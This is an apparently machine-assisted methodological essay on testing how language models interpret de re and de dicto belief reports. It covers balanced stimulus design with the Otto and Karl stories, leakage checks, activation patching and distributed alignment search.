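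Across 500 items, GPT-4 got every de dicto item right when it answered directly, but only 20% of the de re items. It chose the de dicto reading nine times out of ten, which its overall accuracy of 60% does not show. When the prompt told it to reason step by step first, it got 67% of the de re items and 99% of the de dicto items right. GPT-3.5 and a model based on LLaMA also did worse on de re items than on de dicto items, while the fourth model, Koala-13B, scored close to chance on both.

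GPT-4's written reasoning shows one way it misinterpreted de re items. In one item, the intended reading was that the current head of a Prague district was born in a certain town. GPT-4 rejected this reading because she did not yet hold the office on the date in the sentence, but a de re reading doesn't require her to have held it then. In about a third of its step-by-step answers to de re items, GPT-4 concluded that neither reading was correct, though it almost always picked one in the end.

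The preference resembles the one people show in misapprehension stories, but it may have a different cause. A date doesn't describe anyone's state of mind, so these results don't show how even GPT-4 would have interpreted "Anna believes that the mayor took the money".

### Lessons from scope ambiguity

A related ambiguity, in scope, has a better-designed test. "Every conference attendee ate a Big Mac" normally means one burger each, while "Every conference attendee attended a networking event" suggests a single event. The readings differ in whether "every" governs "a" or "a" governs "every". In *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose between two paraphrases of such sentences. They first ran two rounds of norming with 38 people each. They reworded sentences that divided people in the first round and dropped those with less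 than 75% agreement in the second, which left 153 sentences. A new group of people chose the majority interpretation 90% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4 and 88% for the largest Llama 2 model.

They then deleted the ambiguous sentence and asked the models to choose between the paraphrases. GPT-4 still scored 75%, presumably because one paraphrase is often more plausible regardless of the sentence. The smallest Llama 2 model scored higher without the sentence (67%) than with it (58%). On an expanded set of 837 sentences, GPT-4 scored 96% with the sentence and 72% without. A score of 75% on this test would therefore not be evidence that a model had interpreted the ambiguous sentence.

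Kamath and colleagues also tested models without asking a question, using sentences that don't strongly favor either reading. "Bachi usually meets two professors" can continue with "He likes those two professors" or "It's a different pair each time", depending on the reading. They compared the probabilities of the two continuations after the ambiguous sentence and after a similar unambiguous one. The probabilities shifted in the expected direction on average for every model tested this way, though the shift was not significant for the smallest GPT-2 on the original set of 29 items. This kind of measure can detect a shift toward one reading even when a model's top answer stays the same.

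### Tests of current models

Searches up to December 2026 found no published test of how current models handle de re and de dicto readings or substitution in belief reports. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (Saba, 2024) lists a de re/de dicto test as still in progress. It also shows a model wrongly swapping "the capital of Spain" for "Madrid" in a report of what Mary told her friends. This and similar cases are single hand-picked examples without scores.

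*Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025) compared scope interpretation in English and Chinese, using BERT, GPT-2 and seven-billion-parameter Llama models. For "Every child climbed a tree", most models favoured the reading in which each child climbed a different tree, as people do. For "A child climbed every tree", the models with a clear preference favoured the reading in which different children climbed different trees, while people prefer the reading in which a single child climbed them all.

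Other recent work on belief addresses different questions. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) examines 41 open-weight models' reasoning about beliefs that differ from one's own. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) varies the form, evidence, certainty and tone with which people express beliefs. Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a study of whether models acknowledge a user's false beliefs. A model could do well on all three without identifying whose description "the mayor" is.

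The scores of GPT-4 and older models don't show how well current models interpret de re reports, which current models may handle easily. Experimenters therefore have to test the model whose activations they intend to edit.

### A gate before any intervention

The proposed screening test uses 200 stories like Otto's, each with a de re and a de dicto version that have both passed human norming. The model reads each version separately and answers the question about the suspect. It passes a story only if it gets both versions right, and it goes on to the interventions only if it passes at least 160 stories, or 80%. These numbers are invented, and an experimenter could adjust them but should fix them in advance.

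Scoring by pairs gives no credit for a fixed preference. A model that always chose de dicto would get 50% of the individual versions right but pass no pairs. A model that picked one of the two names at random would pass about 25% of the pairs. A model that passes 80% of the pairs must also be at least 80% accurate on each reading.

The experimenter should also record how strongly the model favours one name:

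L = log P(Otto) − log P(Karl)

D = L(de re version) − L(de dicto version)

P(Otto) and P(Karl) are the probabilities the model gives to "Otto" and "Karl" as its answer. If L is 2 in the de re version and −3 in the de dicto version (again, invented values), D is 5, and a patch that moved L from −3 to 2 would reproduce the whole effect of the context. If D is close to zero, the experimenter has no effect to compare a patch with.

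A model could name the wrong suspect because it is mistaken about who is mayor or who Anna thinks is mayor, regardless of how it reads the report, so it should be able to answer both questions correctly. Deleting the report should reduce the share of stories passed to around the level of guessing. Deleting the cue instead makes the two versions identical, so the model's answer shows its default reading. If that default is de dicto, a de dicto cue may change very little inside the model, and only the de re cue may leave a distinctive state to copy.

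The model also has to answer correctly in the format that the intervention will use. GPT-4 improved from 20% to 67% on de re items with dates when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. If a model finds the right reading only when it writes out its reasoning, its answer depends partly on that text, which could weaken the effect of an activation copied at the word "mayor".

A model that fails may have no reading variable, or it may have one that these cues do not set. The experimenter can fairly rewrite the cues and norm the new versions, provided they report the failed attempt. Keeping only the stories the model got right does not adequately replace the gate, because a model that guessed would still get about 50 right.

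## Writing contexts that force one reading

To patch activations between a de re run and a de dicto run, an experimenter needs two texts with the same report and different cues. For the Otto story, a first attempt might put one of these sentences before the report:

De re: "Anna does not know he is the mayor."

De dicto: "Anna has no one in mind."

The two sentences differ in several ways besides the reading, and any of these differences could produce a patching effect.

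| | De re cue | De dicto cue |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "does not" | "no one" |
| Knowledge verb | "know" | None |
| Length | 8 words | 6 words |
| Mentions a man | Yes, "he" | No |
| Repeats "the mayor" | Yes | No |
| Anna suspects a particular man | Yes | No |

They also differ in plausibility. Anna thinks Karl is mayor, so if she believes that the mayor took the money, she presumably has Karl in mind. To make "Anna has no one in mind" fit, the writer would have to remove her mistake about Karl and give her a reason to suspect whoever holds the office, such as a safe that only the mayor can open, and the two readings would then need different stories.

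### Which readings to compare

Zhang and Davidson draw finer distinctions among the readings of their report of Julie's belief about Elizabeth's poem. On the "referential de re" reading, Julie has a particular poem in mind but doesn't think of it as Elizabeth's. On the "referential de dicto" reading, she has a particular poem in mind and thinks of it as Elizabeth's, though Nicole wrote it. On the "attributive de dicto" reading, she has no particular poem in mind and expects whatever Elizabeth entered to win.

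The first attempt compares referential de re with attributive de dicto, so the versions differ in whether Anna suspects a particular man as well as in whose description it is. One of Zhang and Davidson's experiments makes the same comparison, which suits their question of whether people accept each reading. A patching experiment should compare referential de re with referential de dicto, so that Anna suspects a particular man in both versions.

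Comparing the two readings requires a misapprehension context, such as Anna's mistake about the mayor, because an ignorance context supports only the referential de re reading. A test can then use the same story for both readings and change only the cue, though people accept de re reports less readily in misapprehension contexts.

### Keeping the report fixed

Some earlier tests forced a reading by changing the ambiguous sentence. Kamath and Bradford changed "a" to "that" or replaced the verb, and their perception verbs also changed the grammar, as in "John sees a dentist singing" instead of "John believes that a dentist is singing". *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* changed the property in the sentence. These methods work for testing a model's answers, but in a patching experiment they would change the tokens whose activations the experimenter wants to compare. The cue that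 forces the reading should therefore be a separate sentence, and the belief report should be identical in both versions.

The report's wording can also accidentally hint at one reading. An example in *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* is a sentence about a football club in some past month. "The club for which X is head coach" suggests X's present club, while "was head coach" suggests the club X had then. The paper instead uses "the club with X as its head coach", which has no tensed verb. One type of item was removed because it had no acceptable rewording. "The mayor" has no verb, but if Otto had taken office after the theft, it could also mean the previous mayor. Otto should therefore be mayor throughout the story.

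### Leaving the answer open

A context can also reveal the answer, for example if Anna watched Otto empty the safe. Published examples sometimes do this because they were written for a different purpose.

Zhang and Davidson quote two examples that, like the Otto story, have one description and two candidates. In Sudo's example, John interviews Mary and Sue. He knows that one of them is a linguist and wrongly concludes that it is Mary. The report is "John thought that the linguist was nervous", and the context ends with the statement that John thought Sue was nervous. In an earlier example by Romoli and Sudo, set in 2009, Barack Obama is president but John wrongly thinks Al Gore is. The report is "John thinks that the president of the United States is smart", and nothing in the context indicates which of the two men John considers smart.

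Sudo's context lets a reader judge whether the report is true on the de re reading, but a model asked who John thought was nervous could copy "Sue" from the last sentence. Romoli and Sudo's context contains no answer to copy, so it is the better pattern for a patching experiment. Its only shortcoming is that it lacks a cue that determines which reading is meant.

Copying can greatly inflate a score. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked a three-billion-parameter model what one character thinks another believes about the colour of an object. The model scored 94% when the text mentioned only one colour, but 28% when it mentioned both the believed colour and the real one. Guessing between the two would give 50%, but the model tended to name the real colour.

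Copying can also hide the effect of an intervention. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) describe early designs that failed because the text restated a colour close to where the model had to answer. The model could copy that colour instead of using the edited value. The paper's stimuli contain no de re/de dicto contrast, so an experimenter can reuse its controls but not its items.

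A version of the Otto story that leaves the answer open could read as follows. The neighbour now has a name, Ida.

The story reads, "Ida rightly thinks Otto is the mayor. Anna wrongly thinks Karl is the mayor. Ida knows about Anna's mistake. Both women know both men. Money has gone missing from the town hall."

Report: Ida said, "Anna believes that the mayor took the money."

Question: "Whom does Anna suspect?"

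The story mentions each man once and uses the same verb, "thinks", for both women's views of who is mayor. Without a cue, the answer could be either man.

### A cue that names one of the men

The simplest balanced cue is "Anna has never suspected Karl" or "Anna has never suspected Otto", which have the same length and grammar and differ only in the name. If Otto is mayor and Anna has never suspected Karl, the report can only be about Otto, so the reading is de re.

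If Otto were the mayor in every item, though, the name "Karl" in the cue would always go with the de re reading. The men therefore have to swap roles in half the items:

| Real mayor | Man Anna takes to be mayor | Anna has never suspected | Reading | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | Karl | Karl | De re | Otto |
| Otto | Karl | Otto | De dicto | Karl |
| Karl | Otto | Otto | De re | Karl |
| Karl | Otto | Karl | De dicto | Otto |

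"Anna has never suspected Karl" now forces the de re reading in one item and the de dicto reading in another. Each man is also the correct answer once under each reading, so a bias toward one name doesn't improve a model's score.

Such preferences can be large. In Kamath and Bradford's test, changing the believer's name from John to Mary shifted the model's scores by 1.27 points. That is about half the effect of changing an attitude verb to a perception verb, one of the two effects they were looking for.

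The order of the facts also needs to be balanced, so in half the items the sentence about Anna's view of who is mayor comes before the sentence about Ida's. Otherwise a model could do well on one reading by naming whichever man the story mentioned last. Steele and colleagues randomised clause order for this reason and compared accuracy between the two orders. In one of their tasks, two painters each paint an object and a character sees only one of them paint. The three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave the colour the character saw in 87% of cases, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter acted last, so it was partly relying on recency.

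### Crossing out a name

Even with these precautions, a model can answer every item in the table without interpreting "the mayor", by ruling out the man Anna has never suspected and naming the other. It could do this almost as well if the belief report were deleted, since "Anna has never suspected Karl" would still suggest Otto as the answer to a question about her suspect.

A human reader may reason in much the same way. The cue rules out Karl, so Anna must suspect Otto. Ida must therefore be using "the mayor" for the man who really is mayor. The reader identifies the suspect first and works out whether the report is de re or de dicto afterwards, if at all. If a model reasons this way, an activation copied from its run might encode "Otto" or "not Karl" without encoding either reading.

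Adding a third man helps a little. Suppose both women also know Emil, whom neither takes to be mayor. Ruling out Karl now leaves Otto and Emil, and the model needs the report to choose between them. But it could use the report without settling whose description "the mayor" is, by taking the men the story connects with the word "mayor" and eliminating the one in the cue.

Cues based on evidence have the same weakness. "Anna knows that Karl was abroad that week" avoids the word "suspected", but it still works by eliminating Karl. The items in *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* also rely on elimination, because a general fact rules out one interpretation. Elimination is reasonable in a reasoning benchmark, where it is part of the task, but it is a rival explanation of the results in a search for a reading variable.

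### A cue about whose terms the speaker uses

A different kind of cue settles the reading directly and leaves the reader to work out the suspect. It doesn't mention either man:

De re: "The quoted sentence describes people in Ida's terms, not in Anna's."

De dicto: "The quoted sentence describes people in Anna's terms, not in Ida's."

If Ida is using her own terms, "the mayor" means the man she thinks is mayor, so Anna suspects Otto. If Ida is using Anna's terms, it means the man Anna thinks is mayor, so Anna suspects Karl. Only the report contains information about whom Anna suspects, and it does not name him.

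The two versions contain the same words, but their order would reveal the reading if Ida were always the speaker, because "not in Anna's" would then always mean de re. The women therefore swap roles in half the items, just as the men do. In those items, Anna is right about the mayor and says, "Ida believes that the mayor took the money." Because Ida is now the believer, "in Ida's terms, not in Anna's" forces the de dicto reading instead of the de re one.

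A model could also use a shortcut on this cue by taking the first woman mentioned, looking up who she thinks is mayor and giving his name. A second wording blocks the simplest form of this shortcut by first naming the woman who did not choose the words: "The choice of words in the quotation is not Anna's but Ida's."

A stronger control replaces the description in the report with a name. In the original story, Ida speaks and Otto is mayor. If Ida says, "Anna believes that Karl took the money", with the cue that she is using her own terms, the correct answer is Karl, but a model that looked up whom Ida thinks is mayor would answer Otto. A model that answers correctly both for reports with descriptions and for reports with names must at least be using the report to decide whether it matters who is mayor.

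Cues about terms reveal the answer to the question about Anna's own words. They also sound more like instructions than like something a neighbour would say, and people may find them odd or misunderstand them. Zhang and Davidson's materials contain no such cues, so their acceptance rates can't be used to predict how people would respond to them. Cues that name a man are more natural but make it possible to answer by elimination. It makes sense to use both kinds because they have different weaknesses.

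### Cues before and after the report

A cue can come before or after the belief report, and its position limits which tokens can encode the reading, because a token's activations cannot reflect later text.

| Token | Cue before the report | Cue after the report |
|---|---|---|
| "mayor" in the report | Can carry the reading, but also traces of the cue's words | Has the same activations in both versions, so cannot carry the reading |
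| Full stop after the cue | Can carry the cue, but the report has yet to come | Can carry the reading |
| Last token of the question | Can carry the reading | Can carry the reading |

The cue has to come before the report to test whether the model settles the reading when it reaches "the mayor", but attention can also carry information about the cue's wording to that token. A neutral sentence between the cue and the report, such as "It had rained all morning", at least separates the cue's last words from the report. Steele and colleagues used neutral filler in a similar way, to check whether their results depended on nearby words. The model can still attend to the cue even with filler in between.

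Putting the cue last gives the experimenter a way to check the code. The activations at "mayor" are the same in the de re and de dicto versions, so copying them from one to the other should not change the answer. If it does, the experimenter has probably misaligned the tokens or used the wrong story as the donor.

This order also shows how the model processes the report before the cue indicates which reading applies. It might default to one reading at "mayor" and revise it later, or keep both men as candidates until the cue appears.

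Both kinds of cue work in either position without rewording, so the experimenter can vary position alone. The experimenter should also choose pairs of names that the model under test divides into the same number of tokens. If "Otto" were one token and "Karl" two, every later token would be in a different position in the two versions.

### The full set of items

The table gives the eight basic combinations for one story. "Ida on Anna" means that Ida is right about the mayor and reports the belief of Anna, who is wrong. The cue "Ida's, not Anna's" is short for the sentence about terms, and "not Karl" is short for the sentence that the believer has never suspected Karl.

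| Who reports on whom | Real mayor | Cue about terms | Cue naming a man | Reading | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida on Anna | Otto | Ida's, not Anna's | Not Karl | De re | Otto |
| Ida on Anna | Otto | Anna's, not Ida's | Not Otto | De dicto | Karl |
| Ida on Anna | Karl | Ida's, not Anna's | Not Otto | De re | Karl |
| Ida on Anna | Karl | Anna's, not Ida's | Not Karl | De dicto | Otto |
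| Anna on Ida | Otto | Anna's, not Ida's | Not Karl | De re | Otto |
| Anna on Ida | Otto | Ida's, not Anna's | Not Otto | De dicto | Karl |
| Anna on Ida | Karl | Anna's, not Ida's | Not Otto | De re | Karl |
| Anna on Ida | Karl | Ida's, not Anna's | Not Karl | De dicto | Otto |

Each of the eight rows gives two texts, one for each cue, for a total of 16. Each text can present the facts in two orders and place the cue before or after the report, which makes 64 texts per story. The 200 stories suggested for the screening test (an invented number) would give 12,800 texts, not counting the second wording of the cue about terms or the control reports with names.

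The stories should differ in more than their names. One might be about a goalkeeper who broke a window, another about a doctor who wrote an anonymous letter. In each story, the description has to fit exactly one person, and the two candidates should be equally likely culprits. The reports should all have the same grammatical form. Zhang and Davidson suspect that one of their stories behaved differently because its report ended in "was sent by Mike", which may have drawn readers' attention away from the description before it. With only four stories, one unusual story can noticeably affect the result.

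Labelling every text makes it easy to check later whether an effect depends on one version. Steele's published stimuli, *mental spaces*, have labels that record, for example, whether an item uses two distinct values and a randomised clause order. For the Otto items, the labels would be the columns of the table plus the story, the order of the facts, and the cue's position and wording.

### A text-only check

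Before running the language model, the experimenter can test whether the items are balanced by using a much simpler classifier to predict whether the reading is de re or de dicto. The classifier's only input is a bag of words, which lists how often each word occurs in the cue but not the word order. If the items are balanced, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time.

The first attempt fails this check completely, because the word "know" alone identifies every de re item. The balanced items pass, for a reason that doesn't depend on the type of classifier. Every cue c occurs equally often with each reading:

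P(de re | c) = P(de dicto | c) = 1/2

Even a classifier that took word order into account could do no better than chance from the cue alone.

The experimenter should train the classifier on some stories and test it on others, keeping all versions of a story in the same set. If the classifier instead trains on every text except one and is tested on that one, it may score far below 50% even though nothing is wrong with the items. The cue in the held-out text occurs equally often with both readings across the full set, so removing that text leaves the cue slightly more common with the other reading, and the classifier learns this tendency.

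The experimenter should then repeat the check with the words of the whole text and, separately, use the classifier to predict the answer instead of the reading. The words of the whole text still do not predict the reading for either kind of cue, because each text has a counterpart with the same words and the opposite reading. They also do not predict the answer in the items with a cue about terms. But they predict it perfectly in the items with a cue naming a man, because the right answer is always the man mentioned once and the wrong one is always the man mentioned twice. Checking only the reading would have missed the problem of crossing out a name.

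A classifier that receives the whole text in order could learn to predict the reading. No rewriting can prevent this, because people can work out the reading only if something in the text determines it. But the classifier would have to combine different facts for the two kinds of cue. The reading depends on whether the woman whose terms apply is the speaker if the cue is about terms, and on whether the man is the real mayor if the cue names a man. A language model could store either of these facts instead of the reading, but neither would help with the other kind of cue.

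## Patching activations between the two contexts

Once a model passes the screening test, the experimenter can copy activations from the de re version of a story into the de dicto version and see whether the model's answer changes from Karl to Otto. The examples below use the Otto story, with the cue about whose terms the report uses placed before the report. The report is in Ida's terms in the donor (the de re version) and in Anna's terms in the recipient (the de dicto version).

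### The procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs of the model: one on each text, and one on the recipient with a donor activation put in. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add a sweep over all the activations of interest. For the Otto story, the steps are:

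1. Run the de re version (the donor) and store the activation x(i, l) at every token i and layer l.
2. Run the de dicto version (the recipient) and record the probabilities of "Otto" and "Karl" as the answer.
3. Choose one token and one layer. Run the recipient again, but replace its activation there with the donor's. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Record the probabilities of "Otto" and "Karl" again.
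5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other tokens and layers, and then the whole procedure for the other stories.

A transformer gives every possible next token a score, its logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log probabilities. The quantity L from the screening test, log P(Otto) − log P(Karl), is therefore what the patching literature calls the logit difference. The recovery score expresses the change in L as a fraction of the difference between the two versions:

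recovery = (L(patched) − L(recipient)) / (L(donor) − L(recipient))

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that the patched run favours Otto as strongly as the donor run does. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Run | P(Otto) | P(Karl) | L | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De re donor | 0.85 | 0.115 | 2 | |
| De dicto recipient | 0.045 | 0.90 | −3 | |
| Recipient with patch A | 0.68 | 0.25 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
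| Recipient with patch B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

Patch A switches the model's answer to Otto. Patch B still scores 0.6, but it only damages the model, which now gives both names a low probability. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that because the recipient starts out confident in one answer, almost any damage reduces that confidence and moves L towards the other answer. They advise checking the two answers separately as well. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) builds such a check into its measure by counting a changed answer only if the two possible answers have a combined probability of at least 0.30. Patch B would fail this check because its combined probability is 0.04.

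### Choices that change the result

Both guides prefer the logit difference to probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities can also hide effects. In the invented example, P(Otto) is 0.045 in the recipient, so a patch that pushed the model away from Otto could lower it by at most 0.045. Zhang and Nanda found this in GPT-2 small, where measuring probabilities missed one of two attention heads known to work against the right answer.

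The metric can also change which tokens seem to matter. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The total effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. An experimenter using probabilities might therefore conclude that "mayor" matters much more than its neighbours when it matters only slightly more.

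Counting changed answers has a different weakness. If several activations contribute to the answer, the count may reflect only the one that happens to be enough to change it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures for exploring a model and accept counts for confirming a hypothesis. For the Otto items, the experimenter could use L to find promising sites and then, in the final test, report how often the answer changes.

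Patching can only find activations that differ between the two texts, so the choice of texts matters as much as the metric. Zhang and Nanda studied sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Three attention heads copy the right name to the output. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of them, while changing the other two names revealed all three with almost every technique. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), a call for shared reviewing guidelines, lists the choice of the second prompt among the pitfalls of patching and recommends using several sets of prompts. For the Otto story, that means running the sweep with both kinds of cue.

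Some researchers create the second text by adding random noise to a prompt instead of rewriting it. On Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts, adding noise produced peaks two to five times as high as replacing words did, and they suspect that the noise disrupts how the model normally works. The Otto items avoid this problem because both versions are ordinary English.

### What a success at each token would mean

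The two cues differ only in the order of "Ida" and "Anna". Replacing the activations at both names before the first layer amounts to rewriting the cue, so a recovery close to 1 shows only that the model uses the cue. (Replacing just one would give "in Ida's terms, not in Ida's".) The layer at which the effect disappears is more informative, because by then the relevant information from the cue has already reached the later tokens.

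The description has not yet appeared when the model processes "believes". If patching the activation there changes the model's answer, the model may have marked the whole report as being in Ida's terms, or the activation may only be carrying the cue forward to later tokens. A single mark for the whole report would not be enough for reports that contain one de re and one de dicto description, because it could not distinguish between them.

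"Mayor" is the most natural place to look for the reading variable R, but the activation there could also carry the name of the woman whose terms apply, or it could identify Otto if the model has already looked up the mayor. A failed patch is ambiguous too, because later tokens can attend to the recipient's cue and override the patch. The experimenter can block some of these routes by patching every token from "mayor" to the end of the report, but the result then applies only to the group of tokens. Joint effects can also exceed the sum of the individual effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring layers at once, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

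The full stop at the end of the belief report may hold a summary of it. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, analysed this token because earlier work had found that it captures the content of the preceding sentence. By that point the model may already represent the conclusion that Anna suspects Otto, so a successful patch could be copying that conclusion rather than the de re or de dicto reading.

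At the last token of the question, recovery always reaches 1 after the final layer, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. Success there in the last few layers shows only that the patch copied the word "Otto". Earlier layers are more interesting, and Thavarasa and Sukumar found a way to tell what those layers carry. They gave models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by examples and a number. In some donor prompts, they swapped "dog" and "cat" in the rule, so the same condition led to a different answer.

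Swapping the men's roles does the same for the Otto story. In the recipient, Otto is the real mayor but Anna thinks Karl is, and the reading is de dicto, so the answer before patching is Karl.

| Donor's real mayor | Donor's reading | Donor's answer | Result if the patch carries the reading | Result if it carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | De re | Otto | Otto | Otto |
| Karl | De re | Karl | Otto | Karl |
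| Karl | De dicto | Otto | Karl | Otto |

Donors with swapped roles can distinguish the two explanations, unlike the ordinary donor in the top row. In Thavarasa and Sukumar's experiment with Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, the effect of patching the last token matched the donor's condition in layers 20 to 22 and its answer word from layer 23 onwards. A sweep with only the ordinary donor would have shown successful patches throughout these layers without revealing the change.

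### How the effective site moves

The token position where a patch works depends on the layer. Zhang and McCoy gave OLMo-2-13B prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should end in "actor", and patched in activations from a prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor". The patch worked at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers. Thavarasa and Sukumar saw the same shift. Patching the number that the model had to test changed the answer most at layers 14 and 15, and had no effect by layer 20, when the result had moved to the last token.

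In the Otto story, the effect might therefore start at the cue, pass through "mayor" or the full stop, and end at the last token. If it went straight from the cue to the last token, the model would probably be determining the reading only when it reaches the question. A sweep that patched "mayor" only in late layers could miss a reading that was represented there in earlier layers and had since moved to a later token.

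Patching can work at one layer even if an earlier layer computed the reading. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that each layer only adds to the vector. Copying the vector at layer 15 therefore also copies the results of layers 1 to 14 at that token. Once the sweep has found a site, the experimenter can patch the outputs of single layers or attention heads to find where the information comes from.

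A sweep over 100 tokens and 40 layers tests 4,000 patches, and the best of them will look effective partly by chance. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) avoids this by choosing its patching sites on separate data. It scanned eight layers at three token positions on 128 calibration questions, fixed one layer at each of two positions, and tested those sites on 512 questions from a different benchmark. It also replaced activations with themselves, which should change nothing, and added random changes of the same size as the patch. The same controls would work for the Otto items.

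### A recipient without a cue

The de dicto recipient contains a cue that contradicts the donor's reading. If later tokens attend to that cue again, the patch may fail even though it carried the donor's reading. A third version of the story replaces the cue with a neutral sentence, such as "The quoted sentence describes people in plain terms, not in riddles", adjusted to the same number of tokens. This version has no cue against either reading, so patching into it can reveal weaker effects.

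The value of L without a cue also shows the model's default. Suppose it is −2 (another invented value), compared with −3 after the de dicto cue and 2 after the de re cue. From that default, a de re donor could raise L by 4, while a de dicto donor could lower it by only 1. A small effect from the de dicto donor would therefore reflect the default and be little evidence about whether R exists. If a de re patch moved the de dicto recipient only from −3 to −2, it would have cancelled the de dicto cue without establishing the de re reading.

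The closest published experiment uses idioms. Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, gave Llama3.2-1B sentences like "He would kick the bucket because he was so", which can continue with "old" or "angry" depending on the reading. They patched in activations from paraphrases that allow only one reading, with "die" or "kick the container" in place of the idiom. They then measured the total probability of 20 words that fit each reading.

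Patching the word "because" with the figurative donor raised the figurative words by up to 0.17 and lowered the literal ones by at most 0.09. The literal donor raised the literal words by up to 0.13 and lowered the figurative ones by up to 0.10. Oh and colleagues then patched the idiom itself while restoring the original activation at "because", which left only the direct route to the answer. A figurative donor then lowered the literal words by up to 0.25, but a literal donor lowered the figurative words by only 0.10. They conclude that the direct route mainly carries the literal meaning, while the route through "because" favours the figurative one. The de re and de dicto readings might also use different routes, and an experimenter who patched one site in one direction would then find only one of them. The idiom donors differ from the recipient in the words at the patched site, a weakness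 that the Otto items avoid.

### Why both directions matter

Copying an activation from the de re context into the de dicto context tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce the de re answer. The reverse patch tests whether the de re answer depends on the activation it replaces. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests can give different results.

Suppose the model answers "Otto" only if both "mayor" and the full stop carry the de re reading. Patching a de re activation into the de dicto run at one of these tokens changes nothing, because the other is still de dicto. Patching a de dicto activation into the de re run at either token stops the model from answering "Otto". If a de re reading at either token is instead enough for "Otto", a single patch changes the answer in the de dicto run but not in the de re run, where the unpatched token still produces "Otto". A sweep in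 only one direction would miss both tokens in one of these cases.

Running both directions also helps to detect damage. With L at 2 and −3, a patch that always leaves L at 0 scores 0.6 in one direction and 0.4 in the other. Whatever fixed value the damaged model settles on, the two scores add up to 1:

(m − (−3))/5 + (2 − m)/5 = 1

Here m is the value of L after the patch. An activation that fully carries the difference between the versions scores about 1 in each direction, for a total of 2. A patch that only flattens the probabilities or makes the model favour one name cannot produce a total well above 1. A total near 1 is harder to interpret, since a patch that carries half the difference in each direction would also produce it.

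### Swapping part of an activation

Even a perfect score in both directions wouldn't show that the model had stored a reading, because the result could depend on the cue's wording. The donor's vector at "mayor" may contain the information that the cue mentioned Ida first and that her terms apply, as well as the reading itself, and patching copies all of this. Even on the balanced items, the model could then use the copied information about Ida to work out the de re answer after the patch.

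The remedy is to swap only part of the vector. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part to swap. That part can be a combination of the vector's numbers, not just a subset of them. The paper's simplest example is a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both true. Each of the network's two internal numbers mixes both inputs, so swapping one number gives wrong answers. Rotating the pair by 20 degrees undoes the mixing, so that each number corresponds to one input and the swap works perfectly.

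For a vector of d numbers, let U be a table with d rows and k columns. The columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. They span the subspace to be swapped. If h(r) is the recipient's activation and h(d) the donor's, the edited activation is

h(new) = h(r) + U Uᵀ (h(d) − h(r))

Multiplying the difference by Uᵀ measures it along each of the k directions, and multiplying by U turns those k numbers back into a full-length vector. The edited activation matches the donor within the subspace and the recipient everywhere else. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) use the simplest case, in which U is a single direction.

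For example, let d = 2 and k = 1, with direction (0.6, 0.8), recipient (1, 2) and donor (6, 2). The donor minus the recipient is (5, 0), which has a component of 0.6 × 5 = 3 along the direction. The edit adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) to the recipient, giving (2.8, 4.4). This vector has the donor's component along (0.6, 0.8), which is 5.2, and keeps the recipient's component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), which is 0.4.

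### Training the subspace

DAS finds U by trial and correction. The experimenter takes many pairs of donor and recipient and uses the causal model to work out what each swap should do. For the Otto items, the target is the answer that follows from the donor's reading and the recipient's facts:

y = g(question, R(donor), facts(recipient))

The training then adjusts U to make these targets as probable as possible, by minimising

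loss(U) = −Σ log P(y after the swap)

where Σ adds up the terms for all the pairs. The language model's own weights stay fixed. Desai and Nair needed only 80 training steps of 25 pairs for each direction they learned.

The choice of pairs determines what U can learn. If every donor had the same story as its recipient, the donor's answer would always be the target, and U could learn to copy "Otto" or "Karl". Donors with the men's roles swapped prevent this, because their answer differs from the target. The women need to swap roles too, so that the target doesn't depend on whose name comes first in the cue. The training should also include donors with the same reading as the recipient but different wording, for which the right result is no change.

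### Testing the subspace on new items

Geiger and colleagues measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the target answer. Only accuracy on stories held out from training counts.

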